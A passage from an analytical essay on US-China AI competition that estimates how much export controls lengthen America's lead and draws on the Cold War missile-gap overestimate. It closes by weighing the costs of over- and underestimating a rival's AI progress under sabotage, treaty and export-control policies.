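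The earlier formula for a follower with too few chips gives a rough check. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute waits ln(R)/ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. At the end of 2025, the United States had an estimated 15 million H100e and Chinese companies had access to an estimated 2.8 million, so R was about 5.4.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lead with 5.4 times the compute | Lead with 11 times |
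|---|---|---|
| 3× | 18 months | 26 months |
| 10× | 9 months | 12 months |
| 60× | 5 months | 7 months |

Measurements have put Chinese models about four to eight months behind, which fits the faster rates better. If a 5.4-fold advantage goes with a seven-month lead, doubling the advantage to 11-fold would extend the lead to about ten months. Ending distillation could plausibly add the two months needed to reach 12, the lower end of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead, the upper end, would be much harder to get, because China's combined yearly gain from better methods, copying and new chips would have to fall to about 3.3-fold, from the roughly 18-fold that a seven-month lead implies. National totals are a crude substitute for the compute in a single training run, but the lower end of the range looks much more realistic than the upper end.

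Anthropic also answers the objection that a chip shortage will push Chinese developers to find better methods. It argues that finding them takes experiments, which need chips too, so a lead in compute should produce a lead in algorithms. This is a good argument about methods Chinese developers discover themselves, but it is weaker for methods they learn from American companies. In Gan's model, about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, although that share follows from the model's assumptions and nobody has measured it.

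Critics think export controls help China in the long run. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that they may speed up China's development of its own chip industry and of supply chains that future controls could not reach. An article in Lawfare argues that there is a similar effect in software. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Denying China technology may have pushed it to build a cheaper alternative and give it away. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and low prices would have attracted many of them anyway.

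Anthropic argues that China began its main chip programs years before the US export controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output of computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would pursue self-reliance even if Washington loosened the controls, though years of controls may have pushed it to do so. Nobody can observe how fast China's chip industry would have grown without them.

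The two sides disagree largely about when AI will become decisive, which is also the forecast that experts disagree about most. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* states this condition in its title. ChinAI likewise gives more weight to the drawbacks of controls if AI takes at least a decade to have a major effect. If the decisive years come before 2030, a ten-month lead could be valuable, and China is unlikely to have replaced foreign chipmaking equipment by then. If they come in the 2040s, the United States may have used its advantage too early.

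Export controls depend much less on an exact chip count than missile strikes do. If Huawei made three times as much computing power in 2026 as CFR expects, that would still be only about an eighth of Nvidia's output. Officials also can't undo a missile strike, but they can revise a license rule when new figures arrive.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Americans badly overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would deploy intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 on a rocket designed as such a missile. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that Soviet industry could put 100 of these missiles into service during 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that people compared these projections with the number of missiles the United States planned to build and saw a growing Soviet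 lead.

According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, the US Air Force said the Soviets could already have hundreds of missiles, while the CIA thought they had no more than a dozen; they actually had four. British analysts made better estimates from much the same raw intelligence, so the American errors must have come partly from the Americans' assumptions.

The large missile projections described what Soviet factories could build if the government pressed ahead. But Soviet leaders chose to build only a few of their first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design. People can make the same error with a breakout estimate if they treat a minimum time as a forecast. A politician could easily present an estimate of the most China could do with its chips as what China plans to do.

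John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Day rejects the popular story that officials kept the real situation from him until he took office. A year later, President Kennedy learned from new estimates that the gap was a myth, as Bird recounts in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Analysts could finally see from satellite photographs where the missiles were and, more importantly, where they were not. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, an internal 1968 paper, concludes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA was not a neutral judge, but the campaign and the Air Force's claims support its view.

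The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of plans made while officials still feared a missile gap. This was expensive and gave Moscow a reason to build more missiles. Under a policy like MAIM, the same estimates might have led Washington to attack Soviet missile factories.

### Comparing the costs of error

| Policy | If analysts overestimate the rival | If analysts underestimate the rival |
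|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An attack on a harmless project, and perhaps a war | The attack comes too late |
| Treaty | Costly inspections, or no agreement | A cheat finishes before others can respond |
| Export controls | Officials tighten controls needlessly, or drop useful ones because they seem to have failed | Officials sell chips that close the gap, or keep controls that no longer work |

Analysts can't avoid both kinds of error, so they have to decide which is worse. Let F be the cost of acting against a harmless project and M the cost of failing to stop a dangerous one. If acting always works, a government should act when the probability of danger is above

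F/(F + M)

If missing a real dash would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, the threshold is 10 percent. The earlier alarm, which had a 30 percent chance of being real, would then justify an attack even though it was probably false. A government that believes a rival's superintelligence would end its independence will set M very high and act on even weaker evidence. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side a reason to attack first. Sabotage that only delays a project prevents less harm, so its threshold is higher.

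The Cold War analysts believed that an overestimate would only waste money, which was roughly true when governments responded to estimates by building more missiles. If a government were ready to bomb data centers, an overestimate could lead to an unnecessary attack.

The harm from an underestimate would depend on how quickly a rival could use what it had built. The first Soviet bomb surprised the CIA, but the Soviets needed several more years to build a large arsenal, so the United States had time to adjust. CNAS expects something similar with AGI, because a state would still have to turn it into military or economic power, and in some cases might find this too expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a government that learned of the breakthrough a few months late might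 have no good response.

CNAS recommends preparing for both errors. It wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and to be ready to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first. It also proposes an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI. Officials could use the exercise to decide how strong the evidence would have to be before they ordered an attack, while they still had time to debate it.
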